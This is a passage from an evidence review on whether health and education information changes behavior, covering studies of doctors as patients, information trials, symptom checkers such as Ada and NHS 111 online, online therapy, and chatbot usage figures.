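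Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude from other research that advisers, tutors and fellow students matter most in keeping people enrolled, especially those who are the first in their family to go to university. They cite an evaluation of a City University of New York program that doubled graduation rates among students who needed remedial classes. They warn that such help is expensive, and that an online degree that works well for all kinds of students may cost about as much as a campus one. Human support alone isn't enough, since the Open University has provided tutors from the start and most of its students seeking a degree still don't get one.

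The platforms chose the cheaper option of seeking students who were already committed. In May 2018 edX put some of its free material behind a paywall, as Coursera and Udacity had already done. By that October all the major MOOC companies had announced professional master's degrees with universities, mostly in fields such as business and data science. By 2022 Joyner counted more than 50 degrees like Georgia Tech's. He also cites later studies that put typical MOOC completion at 8 to 18%, well above the Harvard and MIT figures, though such rates depend heavily on whom the researchers count.

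Joyner cites research which found that programs such as his still reach students who would not otherwise have gone to graduate school. These programs require a bachelor's degree, though, so they don't serve the people the Open University was built for.

Woodley proposed reducing dropout by making it harder to enroll, through brutal honesty with applicants about the work, and harder to leave. Simpson was wary of the first part. In a small trial at the University of South Africa, students who learned their predicted chances stayed on more often, but he feared that bad odds would scare off people who lacked confidence and would have succeeded. He had in mind a truck driver with no qualifications who went on to take a first-class degree in mathematics.

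## From knowing to doing: experiments with information alone

Most people who register for a free course leave before learning much, so we can't tell from enrollment records how much behavior would change if everyone finished the course and remembered it. Doctors, who have the longest health training and also become patients, come closest to that case. If ignorance were the main reason patients skip their pills or have pointless tests, doctors would be much better patients than everyone else.

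### Doctors as patients

Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019) tested this in *Is Great Information Good Enough?* using ten years of US military health records, which cover nearly 35,000 military doctors. They compared the care these doctors received as patients with that of other officers on the same base in the same year, who had similar pay and demands on their time. Active-duty personnel pay nothing for treatment, so price can't explain any difference between the two groups.

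The researchers mostly chose treatments on which nearly all doctors agree. Some are wasteful, such as a chest X-ray before eye surgery, and others are worthwhile, such as statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with heart disease. Studying both kinds helps separate the effect of knowledge from that of taste. A doctor who simply disliked medical treatment would skip both the X-ray and the statin, while a doctor acting on knowledge would skip only the X-ray.

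As patients, doctors did slightly better, but not on every measure. About 10% of patients had a chest X-ray before a low-risk operation, and the rate among doctors was 2 percentage points lower. But when blood tests were included, doctors were as likely as other officers to have at least one unnecessary test. Doctors had about 15% fewer cesareans among the births where an obstetrician has the most discretion, but meeting the World Health Organization's recommended rate would require a cut of more than half.

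The same pattern holds for taking prescribed medicine. In the first year after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, doctors had enough medicine to cover 74.2% of days, compared with 72.3% for other patients. That difference is about 7% of the gap between other patients and full coverage. Doctors had no detectable advantage in diabetes care or in taking statins. Even at the favorable end of the margin of error, only about half of the doctors with heart disease had enough statins to cover at least 80% of the year.

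Frakes and colleagues treat these differences as a rough upper limit on what giving patients more information could achieve, since no leaflet or website will leave the public better informed than doctors. Most patients would fall well short of that limit. The researchers cite a study in which a neurosurgeon taught 106 patients about their upcoming operations, and the patients averaged 43.5% on a simple test immediately afterwards.

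The ceiling may be too low, because treating doctors make many of these decisions and one well-informed patient can't change their habits. A campaign that informed everybody might change those habits, though Frakes and colleagues know of none that has. The comparison also leaves out whatever the other officers had already learned from their own doctors, so it measures what more knowledge adds to the advice people already get. That makes it suitable for judging a new source of advice, but not the value of medical advice as a whole.

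People who choose medicine may also differ from other officers in ways the records don't show. The Netherlands used to admit medical students by lottery, which avoids this problem. *The effects of medical school on health outcomes* (Leuven, Oosterbeek and de Wolf, 2013) used the lottery results to compare applicants and found that going to medical school had only modest effects on a person's own health, though those who went did drink less alcohol.

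### Doctors who don't follow the guidelines

Swedish doctors follow official advice on medicines less often than other people. Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, checked the prescription records of 5.9 million Swedes against 63 guidelines. The guidelines recommend some drugs, such as statins after a heart attack, and advise against others, such as certain sleeping pills for the elderly. About 149,000 of the Swedes studied were doctors or had a partner, parent or child who was.

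People without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for similar people who had one or were doctors themselves. Most of the difference came from the doctors, whose rate was 8.4 points lower than that of comparable people. Their relatives' rate was only 1.8 points lower.

Income doesn't explain this. Richer people generally follow guidelines more, so doctors' incomes should have pushed the result the other way. Doctors' families did buy more medicines, but a preference for drugs can't be the whole reason, because the gap was about as large for guidelines to take a drug (2.9 points) as for guidelines to avoid one (3.4 points).

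Some doctors may instead have good reasons to disagree. Swedish guidelines tell patients to start with an antibiotic that kills only a narrow range of bacteria, mainly to protect the public, since heavy use of broader antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But a patient with a chest infection may well prefer the broader drug. The gap was widest for this guideline, at 5.2 points. In pregnancy, it was 1.2 points for drugs that women should avoid altogether and 2.3 points for drugs that they may take when clearly necessary. This is roughly the pattern we would expect from people who understand the reasons for a rule.

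Informed disagreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, however. For the guidelines on the elderly and on particular diagnoses, the gap was 3.4 points where the evidence was strongest and 3.7 points where it was weaker, a difference that could be due to chance. Some doctors may be overconfident. Finkelstein and colleagues cite several studies in which patients did worse when practitioners departed from prescribing guidelines, but they leave open whether the Swedish doctors were right.

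Adherence is therefore an awkward outcome to forecast, because sensible exceptions count as failures. The baseline is also low, since Swedes followed these guidelines only about half the time even though medicines cost patients little in Sweden.

### A doctor in the family

Doctors may help their relatives' health more than their own. Chen, Persson and Polyakova (2019), in *The roots of health inequality and the value of intra-family expertise*, found that Swedes with a doctor or nurse in the family were 10% more likely to live past 80 than similar people without one. Such families may simply care more about health, so the researchers used medical school lotteries to make a fairer comparison. In some years, Swedish medical schools had more applicants with top grades than places and drew lots to choose among them, so chance determined which families were more likely to gain a doctor.

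Over the next six to eight years, the winners' older relatives had fewer heart attacks than the losers' and took their heart medicines more reliably. The winners' younger relatives had more vaccinations and fewer hospital admissions.

The lotteries were too recent to reveal much about length of life, so the researchers compared doctors' relatives with lawyers' relatives, because the two professions have similar incomes and status. Twenty-five years after the future doctor or lawyer started university, 17% of the lawyers' older relatives had died. The share was 1.7 points lower, or about 10%, among the doctors' older relatives. This comparison did not use a lottery, however, and families that produce doctors may differ from families that produce lawyers.

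In *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?*, Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2019) used the much larger Dutch lottery. Their data cover the parents of 22,000 applicants from 1988 to 1999, whereas only 188 Swedish applicants had won a place by lot. Many losers applied again, so winning the first lottery raised the chance of becoming a doctor by only 36 percentage points. They corrected for this in much the same way that Angrist and Hull corrected for people who ignored their colonoscopy invitations.

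Having a child become a doctor made no detectable difference to whether parents were alive at the end of 2018, and no clear difference to how often they saw a specialist, went into hospital or took medicines. Artmann and colleagues also repeated the comparison with lawyers' families on Dutch data. Doctors' fathers were less likely to die than lawyers' fathers from soon after the child started university. The child's medical knowledge is unlikely to have caused a difference that early, which suggests the families already differed.

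The Dutch and Swedish results on mortality are closer than they look. For fathers, the Dutch estimate has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so a benefit of 1.7 points remains possible. In Sweden, the mortality gap between doctors' and lawyers' relatives appeared only about eight years after the doctors and lawyers started university, as one would expect if the doctors caused it.

A more recent Dutch study found a benefit from having a doctor in the family. In *Can Personal Access to Medical Expertise Overcome Vaccine Hesitancy?*, Anderson, Diris and colleagues (2026) used the medical school lotteries to study relatives aged 60 and over. Those with a doctor in the family were more likely to get the second COVID-19 booster, which the government recommended for their age group, especially if the doctor was a woman.

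| Study | People compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frakes and colleagues | US military doctors and other officers | Care that matches guidelines | Doctors slightly better, not always |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | Swedish doctors and close relatives, and similar people | 63 medication guidelines | 3.8 points lower |
| Chen and colleagues | Relatives of Swedish lottery winners and losers | Prevention and heart disease | Better over 6 to 8 years |
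| Chen and colleagues | Relatives of Swedish doctors and lawyers | Deaths after 25 years | 1.7 points lower |
| Artmann and colleagues | Parents of Dutch lottery applicants | Deaths by 2018 | No detectable difference |
| Anderson and colleagues | Older relatives of Dutch lottery applicants | Second COVID-19 booster | More likely |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A family that insists on stronger antibiotics, which counts against it in one Swedish study, can still have fewer heart attacks, which counts in its favor in the other. Persson and Polyakova worked on both studies and evidently saw no contradiction. Doctors' families were no less likely than others to follow the guideline on statins after a heart attack, where the patient's own survival is at stake.

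Prompting may matter as well. A doctor with high blood pressure knows what to do but may have nobody to remind him, whereas a doctor's mother has a daughter who calls and asks whether she is taking her pills. Chen and colleagues think reminders and frequent conversations with someone the patient trusts explain their results better than special treatment from the doctor's colleagues. That would fit their finding that relatives who lived closer to the doctor benefited more. But Artmann and colleagues found no larger effect on parents who lived within 40 kilometers of their child, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

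The Dutch parents may also have had less to gain from having a doctor in the family. Their children had finished the academic track at school, and most of the parents probably knew how to get good care from a system that serves everyone. A doctor might make more difference in a poorer family, but a lottery among medical school applicants can't test that.

### Telling ordinary people

Most people lack a doctor's training, and a public campaign usually gives them only a few facts. In randomized trials, giving people such facts has sometimes changed their behavior a great deal and sometimes not at all.

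*The Role of Simplification and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with H&R Block, an American tax preparation company. To get government money for college, American families must fill in a form that then had more than a hundred questions. For some low- and middle-income families, chosen at random, the tax preparer filled in most of the form from their tax return, helped with the rest, and gave them an estimate of the aid they could expect. Another group received the estimate but no help with the form.

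Families who received help were much more likely to apply, and their children were more likely to go to college. In the version published in 2012, the share of high school seniors who completed two years of college within three years rose from 28% to 36%. Information alone had no significant effect on applications. The study may have missed a small effect, but the two groups clearly differed. Families who got only information knew how much aid they could get, but they still had to fill in the form themselves.

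Information alone did much more in the Dominican Republic. Jensen (2010), in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, asked eighth-grade boys how much more they would earn if they finished secondary school. Their guesses were far below the actual difference in earnings. Boys at randomly chosen schools then heard a statement of the real figures, which took a few minutes to read out. Over the next four years they completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of schooling than boys at other schools, at least twice the effect that Karger found for growing up near a Carnegie library.

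The boys from the poorest families raised their estimates too, but they stayed in school hardly any longer. They may have believed the figures and been unable to afford the schooling. The figures may also have been too high, because they came from comparing men who had finished secondary school with men who had not, and the two groups differed in other ways.

*Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (Dupas, 2011) reports an experiment in western Kenya in which a speaker made a short visit to schools and told teenagers that older men were more likely to have HIV than boys their own age. Over the following year, 28% fewer girls became pregnant than at schools without the visit. The girls did not report giving up sex, but they seem to have chosen boys their own age over older men. Training teachers to deliver the national curriculum, which taught abstinence until marriage, had no effect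 on pregnancies.

The most precise estimate comes from a study of text messages sent to farmers. Acid soil reduces maize harvests in parts of Kenya and Rwanda, and few farmers there had tried agricultural lime, a cheap remedy. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated six programs, with about 128,000 participants, that sent texts recommending lime and sometimes particular fertilizers. The researchers counted orders and redeemed discount coupons, so they did not have to rely on farmers' own reports.

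Sending farmers the messages raised the share who knew that lime treats acid soil by about 8 percentage points, and the share who followed the recommendations by about 2 points. These estimates include everyone who was sent the messages, whether or not they read them. In the four trials with surveys, between 54% and 92% of these farmers remembered getting farming advice by text.

The texts probably acted partly as reminders. They seem to have worked about as well on farmers who already knew about the products, and their effect faded after one season unless new messages arrived. If they did act partly as reminders, fewer than one in four of the farmers who learned about lime from them bought it because of what they had learned.

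Fabregas and colleagues tested several ways to improve the messages. Advice based on local soil tests did no better than general advice. Wording that drew on psychology, such as telling farmers what others were doing, did no better either, and a phone call from a field officer had no detectable added effect. Sending the same message more often helped a little.

Only some of the six trials found a statistically significant effect, but the results are consistent with similar effects in all six. Someone who read just one of the trials without a significant effect might have concluded that text messages don't work. Survey answers could mislead in the other direction, because the estimated effect on lime use was larger in farmers' own reports than in sales records.

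Text messages can be worth their cost even if only two more farmers in every hundred follow the advice. A message in Kenya could cost less than a third of a cent, and the researchers estimate that a very large program would return about $46 in benefits for every dollar spent. They did not measure harvests, so the estimate assumes that lime and fertilizer raise yields on ordinary farms roughly as much as agronomists' studies indicate.

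### Between intending and doing

Financial education also improves knowledge more than behavior. *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022) combined 76 randomized trials covering more than 160,000 people. Lessons on saving, borrowing and budgeting raised scores on financial knowledge tests by about 0.20 SD and improved financial behavior by about 0.10 SD.

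An older review, *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014), was much more pessimistic. It found that financial education explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behavior. That corresponds to an effect of about 0.06 SD, so the two reviews differ less than their headline results suggest.

People can also learn something, decide to act on it and then not do so. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions, for example to exercise or use condoms. Intentions rose by 0.66 SD on average and behavior by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much. Persuasion had already worked in these experiments, so a forecaster can't assume the same ratio for everyone who hears a message. The gap between intention and behavior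 can also be much larger when the action takes months, as it was for the Harvard and MIT students who meant to finish a free course.

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) is a review of meta-analyses that compares many ways of changing behavior. Among programs aimed at individuals, those that tried to increase knowledge had the smallest effects. Programs that tried to change beliefs did somewhat better, and those that built practical skills or habits did better still. Among programs that changed people's circumstances, the most effective made the behavior easier to carry out, followed by those that gave people social support.

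The H&R Block trial fits this ranking well, but the result from the Kenyan schools does not, since a single fact had a large effect there. One reason may be that many knowledge programs tell people what they already know, such as that smoking is bad for them. The average effect of such programs is a fair starting estimate for another health leaflet, but it may be too low for a message that corrects a mistake.

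### When information is enough

The trials that worked differ from those that did not in several ways at once, so they are a better guide to where information will help than to how much. Still, the large effects have much in common.

Information changed behavior where people were wrong about a fact that mattered to a decision. The Dominican boys thought school paid badly, and many Kenyan teenagers did not know that older men were the riskier partners. Correcting the mistake gave them a reason to choose differently. Officers with high blood pressure, by contrast, had presumably already heard from their doctors that they should take the pills, which would explain why having a medical degree made so little difference.

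The information also has to be specific enough to act on. The Kenyan teenagers learned which partners to avoid, and this was more useful to them than advice to avoid sex. But more detail is not always better. Tailoring advice to the local soil did not help the farmers, who mainly needed to know what to buy.

Acting on the information must also be easy. Frakes and colleagues cite a study of shopping records in which pharmacists bought the generic version of a headache pill about 91% of the time, compared with 74% for the average shopper. Pharmacists know that the two versions contain the same drug, and to use that knowledge they only have to pick up a different, less expensive box. The families at H&R Block, by contrast, faced a long form, and the poorest Dominican boys faced years without a wage.

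People must also trust the person giving them the information. Steinmayr studied small rural municipalities in Austria, where some family doctors were among the 199 who had signed an open letter expressing doubts about the COVID-19 vaccines. These doctors lowered the local vaccination rate by 5.6 percentage points, even though their patients could read the same official advice as everyone else. Patients there usually choose the nearest family doctor, so the result is unlikely to come from patients picking doctors who shared their opinions. The trust that helps a doctor's relatives get a booster can also lead patients to follow bad advice.

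A single message suits a one-time decision better than a habit. A booster takes one appointment, but people have to decide to take blood pressure pills every morning. The farmers' purchases fell back within a season of the texts stopping.

A forecaster can apply the same conditions to a symptom checker or a chatbot. A man with high blood pressure probably learns nothing new from reading that he should eat less salt. But if he reads that the ibuprofen he takes for his back may be raising his blood pressure, he may learn something he can act on the same day, provided he believes it.

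## Health websites and symptom checkers: what users did with the advice

People who use a symptom checker meet several of the conditions under which information changes behavior. They have a question, they want the answer that day, and the answer usually names one next step, such as seeing a doctor within three days. Getting it takes a few minutes, whereas a free course takes weeks. Even so, many users did not follow the advice, and England's national advice services did not reduce emergency visits as planners had hoped.

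### How a symptom checker works

Ada, made by the Berlin company Ada Health, is one of the most widely used symptom checkers. Users enter their age, sex, main complaint and a few existing illnesses. Ada asks follow-up questions, then lists one to five possible conditions and recommends how urgently to seek care (Fraser 2022, *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*).

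Ada ranks the conditions with a Bayesian network. Each condition has a starting probability, and each answer raises or lowers it according to how often that condition causes that symptom. Suppose that of 100 people with a bad cough, 90 have a cold and 10 have pneumonia, and that 10% of those with colds and 60% of those with pneumonia have a high fever. Of the 15 people with a high fever, nine have colds and six have pneumonia, so a user who reports one has a 40% chance of pneumonia, up from 10%.

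A cold is still the more likely explanation, but a sensible program would tell this user to see a doctor the same day, because missing pneumonia does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. Most designers reason this way, so symptom checkers tend to be cautious.

Other checkers follow fixed rules. NHS 111 online, the triage website of England's National Health Service, uses the same algorithm as the 111 phone line. According to the NHS, users choose from about 120 topics, answer questions about their main symptom and learn which service they need, but don't get a diagnosis. Users who have to answer more questions are likely to have less serious problems, presumably because questions about emergencies come first.

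### Accuracy and plans

Researchers have studied whether the advice was right, what users said they would do next, and what they actually did. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the others.

Most accuracy studies use written descriptions of patients. Fraser's team instead gave Ada to 40 patients waiting in a Rhode Island emergency department. In 70% of the 30 cases with a usable diagnosis, one of Ada's top five conditions matched what the hospital found. Three physicians who read the patients' answers averaged 69% with three guesses each. At least two of the three considered Ada's urgency advice unsafe in 14% of cases. The patients never saw the advice, so we don't know whether they would have followed it.

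*Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans for Seeking Care* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of users' plans. It covers 158,083 sessions with Buoy Health, a free checker that asked users before and after the session what care they intended to seek. The share who were unsure fell from 34% to 21%. Among users who named a level of care both times, 65% kept their plan, 32% switched to less urgent care and 4% switched to more urgent care.

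These figures probably overstate the fall in urgency. Self-treatment and waiting were options only in the second question, so users who had meant to wait all along may have picked primary care in the first. Also, only 12% of sessions included answers to both questions, and the researchers could not observe what anybody did next.

### The ESSENCE study

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) compared the care people planned to seek with what they then did. The study, ESSENCE, followed adults who used the symptom checker Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network. Participants said what care they planned to seek, answered Ada's questions, read its report and stated their plan again. The app then showed buttons for follow-up services, such as booking a video consultation. The researchers looked up each participant's CUF visits over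 the next 14 days and emailed those who had none to ask what they had done.

| Step | People | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 33,746 | |
| Consented | 20,387 | 60.4% |
| Stated a plan and finished Ada's questions | 16,159 | 79.3% |
| Answered the question about plans after the advice | 4,812 | 29.8% |
| Shared their report with CUF | 1,533 | 31.8% |
| Left after removing test cases and duplicates | 1,470 | 96.0% |
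| Behavior known | 721 | 49.1% |

The researchers therefore know what happened to about 2% of the people they invited. Much of the loss of participants comes from the study itself, since people can use the tool without joining a study, sharing a report or answering an email. Four in five of those who consented finished Ada's questions, a far higher completion rate than that of free courses.

The drop from 16,159 to 4,812 is harder to interpret. The 11,347 people who left would have had to click through and answer a question to see the booking buttons. Some were probably tired of surveys, some may have had what they came for, and others may have read the advice and decided not to follow it.

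The remaining participants were not typical users. Sharing a report with a CUF doctor mostly makes sense for someone who plans to see one, and only 7% of the participants had planned to manage at home, compared with 14% of everyone who completed an assessment. The last step skewed the sample further, because people who went to a CUF emergency department were included automatically, while those who recovered at home were included only if they answered an email.

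By the study's count, 33.0% of the 1,338 people who answered the question about plans both times changed their plan immediately. This includes 30 people who were unsure both times, and without them the share is about 31%. Unlike in the Buoy study, slightly more people moved to more urgent care than to less urgent care.

Behavior changed much more than plans did. 59.1% got a different level of care from the one they had first planned. This includes people who had been unsure, for whom anything they did counted as a change. Among those who had a plan, 53% departed from it.

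| Level of care | Planned before the advice | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Unsure | 13.0% | |

Plans that people made after reading Ada's advice matched their behavior only 45.4% of the time. Excluding people who were unsure, the figure is 47%, the same as for plans made before using Ada. People's stated intentions therefore predicted their behavior no better after the advice than before it, which is a problem for studies like Winn's that measure only intentions.

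The advice is also unlikely to explain the most striking change, the move from specialists to primary care. After reading Ada's report, 57.3% of people planned to see a specialist, up slightly from 53.0% before, but far fewer saw one. The most likely reason is that the app then showed them primary care appointments and video consultations they could book immediately. People may also have gone to primary care because no specialist could see them within two weeks.

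The suitability of care followed the same pattern. For patients who did not go to an emergency department, three senior CUF doctors judged that 30% of first plans were appropriate, compared with 35% of plans after the advice and 64% of the care people received. Most of the improvement came after people had read the advice and restated their plans. This resembles the H&R Block trial, where information did little without practical help. Cotte and colleagues have no record of who clicked which button, and they attribute the changes to the whole package of advice and booking links.

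The paper's counts show that 96 people planned an emergency visit and 152 made one, although its discussion mentions reduced emergency visits. Thirty-seven of the 96 went elsewhere, and doctors who reviewed 29 of those cases agreed in 27 that emergency care had been unnecessary. But 93 people who had not planned an emergency visit made one. This may have been good for them, since the reviewers considered 72% of all the emergency visits appropriate. Some of the rise may also come from the records, which capture emergency visits better than decisions to stay home.

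ESSENCE had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their plans anyway, for example because a fever went down or got worse within two weeks. Six of the eleven authors work for Ada Health, and one of them ran the statistical analysis, though a CUF statistician independently audited it. This commercial interest matters less than the missing control group, because even a neutral team could not have separated Ada's effect from the course of the illness without one.

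A randomized trial by Kopka and colleagues, cited by Cotte and colleagues, gives better evidence that a symptom checker can change people's judgment. Laypeople chose the right level of care 53.2% of the time before using a checker and 64.5% afterward. The experiment took place outside any clinic, though, so it measured judgment rather than behavior.

### Asking again for a different answer

Users also don't necessarily accept the first answer. Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App*, studied 62,006 people who used a private Brazilian hospital's app to reach its online urgent care. Only 37% went through the triage questions once, and about 28% did so four or more times.

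People whom the app first told to go to an emergency department were more likely to restart the triage than people it referred to a video consultation. Some may have had a second symptom to report, but since the app was also the way to reach a doctor by video, many were probably changing their answers to get the consultation they wanted. A count of completed triages would therefore overstate how many people accepted the advice.

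### What national services did to demand

If free advice kept people with minor problems at home, calls and visits to other health services would fall. England has tested this three times. NHS Direct, a phone line staffed by nurses, opened in three areas in 1998. The chief medical officer, whose report led to the service, hoped it might help limit demand for ambulances, emergency departments and family doctors.

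Munro, Nicholl and colleagues (2000), in *Impact of NHS Direct on demand for immediate care*, found no clear change in ambulance journeys or emergency visits in NHS Direct's first year. Calls to the cooperatives that family doctors used to cover nights and weekends had been rising by 2.0% a month but began to fall by 0.8% a month, while calls to six nearby cooperatives without NHS Direct kept rising as before.

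*The impact of NHS Direct* (Munro, Sampson and Nicholl, 2005) found the same pattern nationally. Calls to the cooperatives fell by 3% at once and then by almost 8% a year, while emergency demand barely changed. Both services answered worried people by phone at night, so NHS Direct could plausibly replace some calls to the cooperatives. The study couldn't determine whether daytime appointments rose or fell.

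*A cost-minimisation study of 1,001 NHS Direct users* found a larger effect than the national figures show, about 25% fewer visits to emergency departments and family doctors, by comparing what callers did with what they said they would otherwise have done. That difference is a reason to distrust savings estimated this way. ESSENCE participants did not predict their own behavior well even two weeks ahead.

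NHS 111 replaced NHS Direct. In *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites*, Turner, O'Cathain and Knowles (2013) compared four pilot areas with three others and found no overall change in emergency visits or ambulance calls, but ambulance callouts rose by 2.9%.

NHS 111 online began in 2017, and policymakers expected it to reduce calls to the phone line and steer less urgent cases away from emergency care. *Impact of NHS 111 online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and Simpson, 2021) examined monthly figures from 18 areas before and after it started. In a month with 1,000 more online contacts, the phone line assessed about 1.3% more calls, though the true effect could have been zero. Across phone and online advice combined, recommendations to call an ambulance rose by 6.7% and recommendations to go to an emergency department rose by 5.0%.

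In surveys, online users were also less likely than callers to say they had fully followed the advice (67.5% versus 88%) and more likely to have contacted no health service in the following week (31% versus 16%). The two groups may have differed in how ill they were. Turner and colleagues had no comparison areas without the online service, and some of their estimates changed direction under a different statistical model. They calculated that running both services would cost more than the phone line alone unless at least 38% of phone contacts moved online.

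There is little sign that so many callers moved online. The NHS 111 phone line received over 19 million calls in 2019/20, according to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, and 19.9 million in 2025/26, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). Meanwhile, the online service grew to 7.8 million completed assessments in 2024/25. There might have been more calls without it, especially after a pandemic, but the number has not fallen.

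Low uptake does not explain this result. NHS England's *111 online 2024/25* (2025) shows that about 8.2 million people started an assessment and 95% finished it, in a median time of 82 seconds. However, the site had 30.5 million visits, and what most of the other visitors wanted is unknown.

The content of the advice is a better explanation. Only 8% of completed assessments ended with a recommendation of self-care, and 44% sent the user to primary care. When NHS Direct opened, its nurses recommended self-care to 30 to 35% of the callers they assessed. A cautious algorithm can't keep many people at home, even if every user follows its advice.

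Users did not always follow the advice. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* reports Lewis and colleagues' finding that fewer than 70% of the people whom the phone service referred to an ambulance or emergency department went to one. Of those told to look after themselves, 11% went to an emergency department within 48 hours.

Forecasts of savings from symptom checkers often ignore whether users follow the advice and what they would have done without it. *Engagement With the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Coronavirus Self-Checker*, an analysis of more than 16 million conversations with the American government tool, suggested that 69.3% of users might not have sought medical care if they had all followed the tool's recommendations. But many of them had reported no symptoms and were unlikely to see a doctor anyway, so the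 tool would have saved few visits among them.

### Free therapy online

A symptom checker gives its advice in one use, but therapy takes several sessions, so how much of it people complete matters more. Eysenbach reported that hardly any casual visitors to MoodGYM, the free depression website, finished it, but his figures did not measure whether offering it made people less depressed.

Simon Gilbody and colleagues recruited 691 patients with depression from general practices in England for the REEACT trial, published in the *BMJ* in 2015. All of them continued to receive usual care from their family doctor. One randomly chosen group also got access to MoodGYM, and another to a commercial program called Beating the Blues. Although the researchers phoned patients in these two groups regularly to encourage them, the median patient completed one session of MoodGYM or two of Beating the Blues.

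After four months, 49% of the MoodGYM group and 50% of the Beating the Blues group were still depressed, compared with 44% of those who received only usual care from a family doctor. The differences were within the margin of error, so offering online therapy had no detectable added benefit. The trial is weak evidence about what a full course would do, because so few patients took one. It is much better evidence for a health service deciding whether to offer the programs, since its patients would probably use them about as little.

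Phone calls from the research team did not solve the problem of getting people to persist, just as small prompts had not in the MOOC experiments. Depression makes persisting even harder, because low energy and loss of interest are symptoms.

### When the internet changed births

The services described so far were built to give health advice, and their effects on behavior were small or hard to measure. Ordinary internet access had a clearer effect on how English women gave birth. *Mums Go Online* (Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues, 2020) covers births between 2000 and 2011, when broadband ran over old telephone lines and slowed with distance from the local exchange. Engineers drew the exchange areas in the 1930s for phone calls, so neighboring groups of about 600 households could have very different connection speeds for reasons unrelated to health or income.

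Mothers in the better-connected areas were 2.5% more likely to have a cesarean. Since a little over a fifth of births were by cesarean, that is about one extra operation per 180 births. The increase came from planned operations, and first-time mothers were 6% more likely to have one. Emergency cesareans, which doctors decide on during labor, did not increase.

Hospitals had no financial reason to do more of these operations, because their budgets were fixed and their staff were salaried. Different doctors can't explain the gap either, because nearly all the mothers in each pair of neighboring areas used the same hospitals. The remaining explanation is that the mothers asked for something different. This is an inference from who changed and who didn't, because Amaral-Garcia and colleagues can't observe what anyone read.

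It makes sense that information had an effect here, because how to give birth is a single decision with a deadline, and a pregnant woman has months to look things up. First-time mothers, who have the most to learn, changed the most. Low-income mothers also changed more than others, and by 2011 the gap in cesarean rates between high-income and low-income mothers had nearly closed. Free knowledge can therefore reach people who had less of it before, which is surprising given the MOOC records from poor countries.

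But the health of mothers and babies did not measurably improve, and the extra cesareans cost at least £6.5 million a year. The American military doctors had slightly fewer cesareans than other patients, so medical training and the internet seem to have had opposite effects. Changing behavior is a success only if the new behavior is better, and people who read advice and stories online may learn mainly that they can ask for a treatment.

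Van Parys and Brown, in *Broadband Internet Access and Health Outcomes*, estimate that the spread of broadband between 1999 and 2008 improved the outcomes of common procedures by 5% in Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, mostly because patients chose better hospitals and doctors. The English mothers had little choice of hospital, so the internet could change what they asked for but could do little to change where they went.

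## What AI chatbots change: reach, effort and persuasion

The English mothers with faster broadband could look up almost anything, but they had to find the right page and work out whether it applied to them. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language and do much of that work for their users. They have clearly raised uptake, the first step after access. Their effect on the later steps is harder to judge, because difficulty finding information was only one of many reasons people failed to benefit from libraries and courses.

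### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). CTV News reported that the company had passed one billion active users less than four years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users by late October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

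Free online courses reached far fewer people than chatbots have. Harvard's and MIT's courses attracted 5.63 million people in about six years, with 1.1 million newcomers in their best year. Gemini gained 350 million monthly users in the past year, about 300 times as many as that best year. The comparison is rough, since Harvard and MIT taught only some of the world's free online courses and Google's figure is a net change, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

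However, a monthly user may have opened the app only once, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave no daily figures with its results. OpenAI says people use the technology more deeply as they gain confidence in it, CTV News reports. That would be a good sign, because most people who tried a MOOC did not come back the next year, but a count of active users leaves out everyone who tried a product and stopped.

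Free access also has limits that user numbers don't show. In October Google removed two of its three Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite, Rijo reports, and its newer Gemini 4 Argon is available only to paying consumers. A trial of a company's strongest model may therefore overstate what free users get.

### What people ask about

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study that OpenAI released in 2025, that about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. In separate OpenAI data, reported in EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*, more than 5% of messages were about health. If the two categories overlap little, about one message in seven concerns learning or health.

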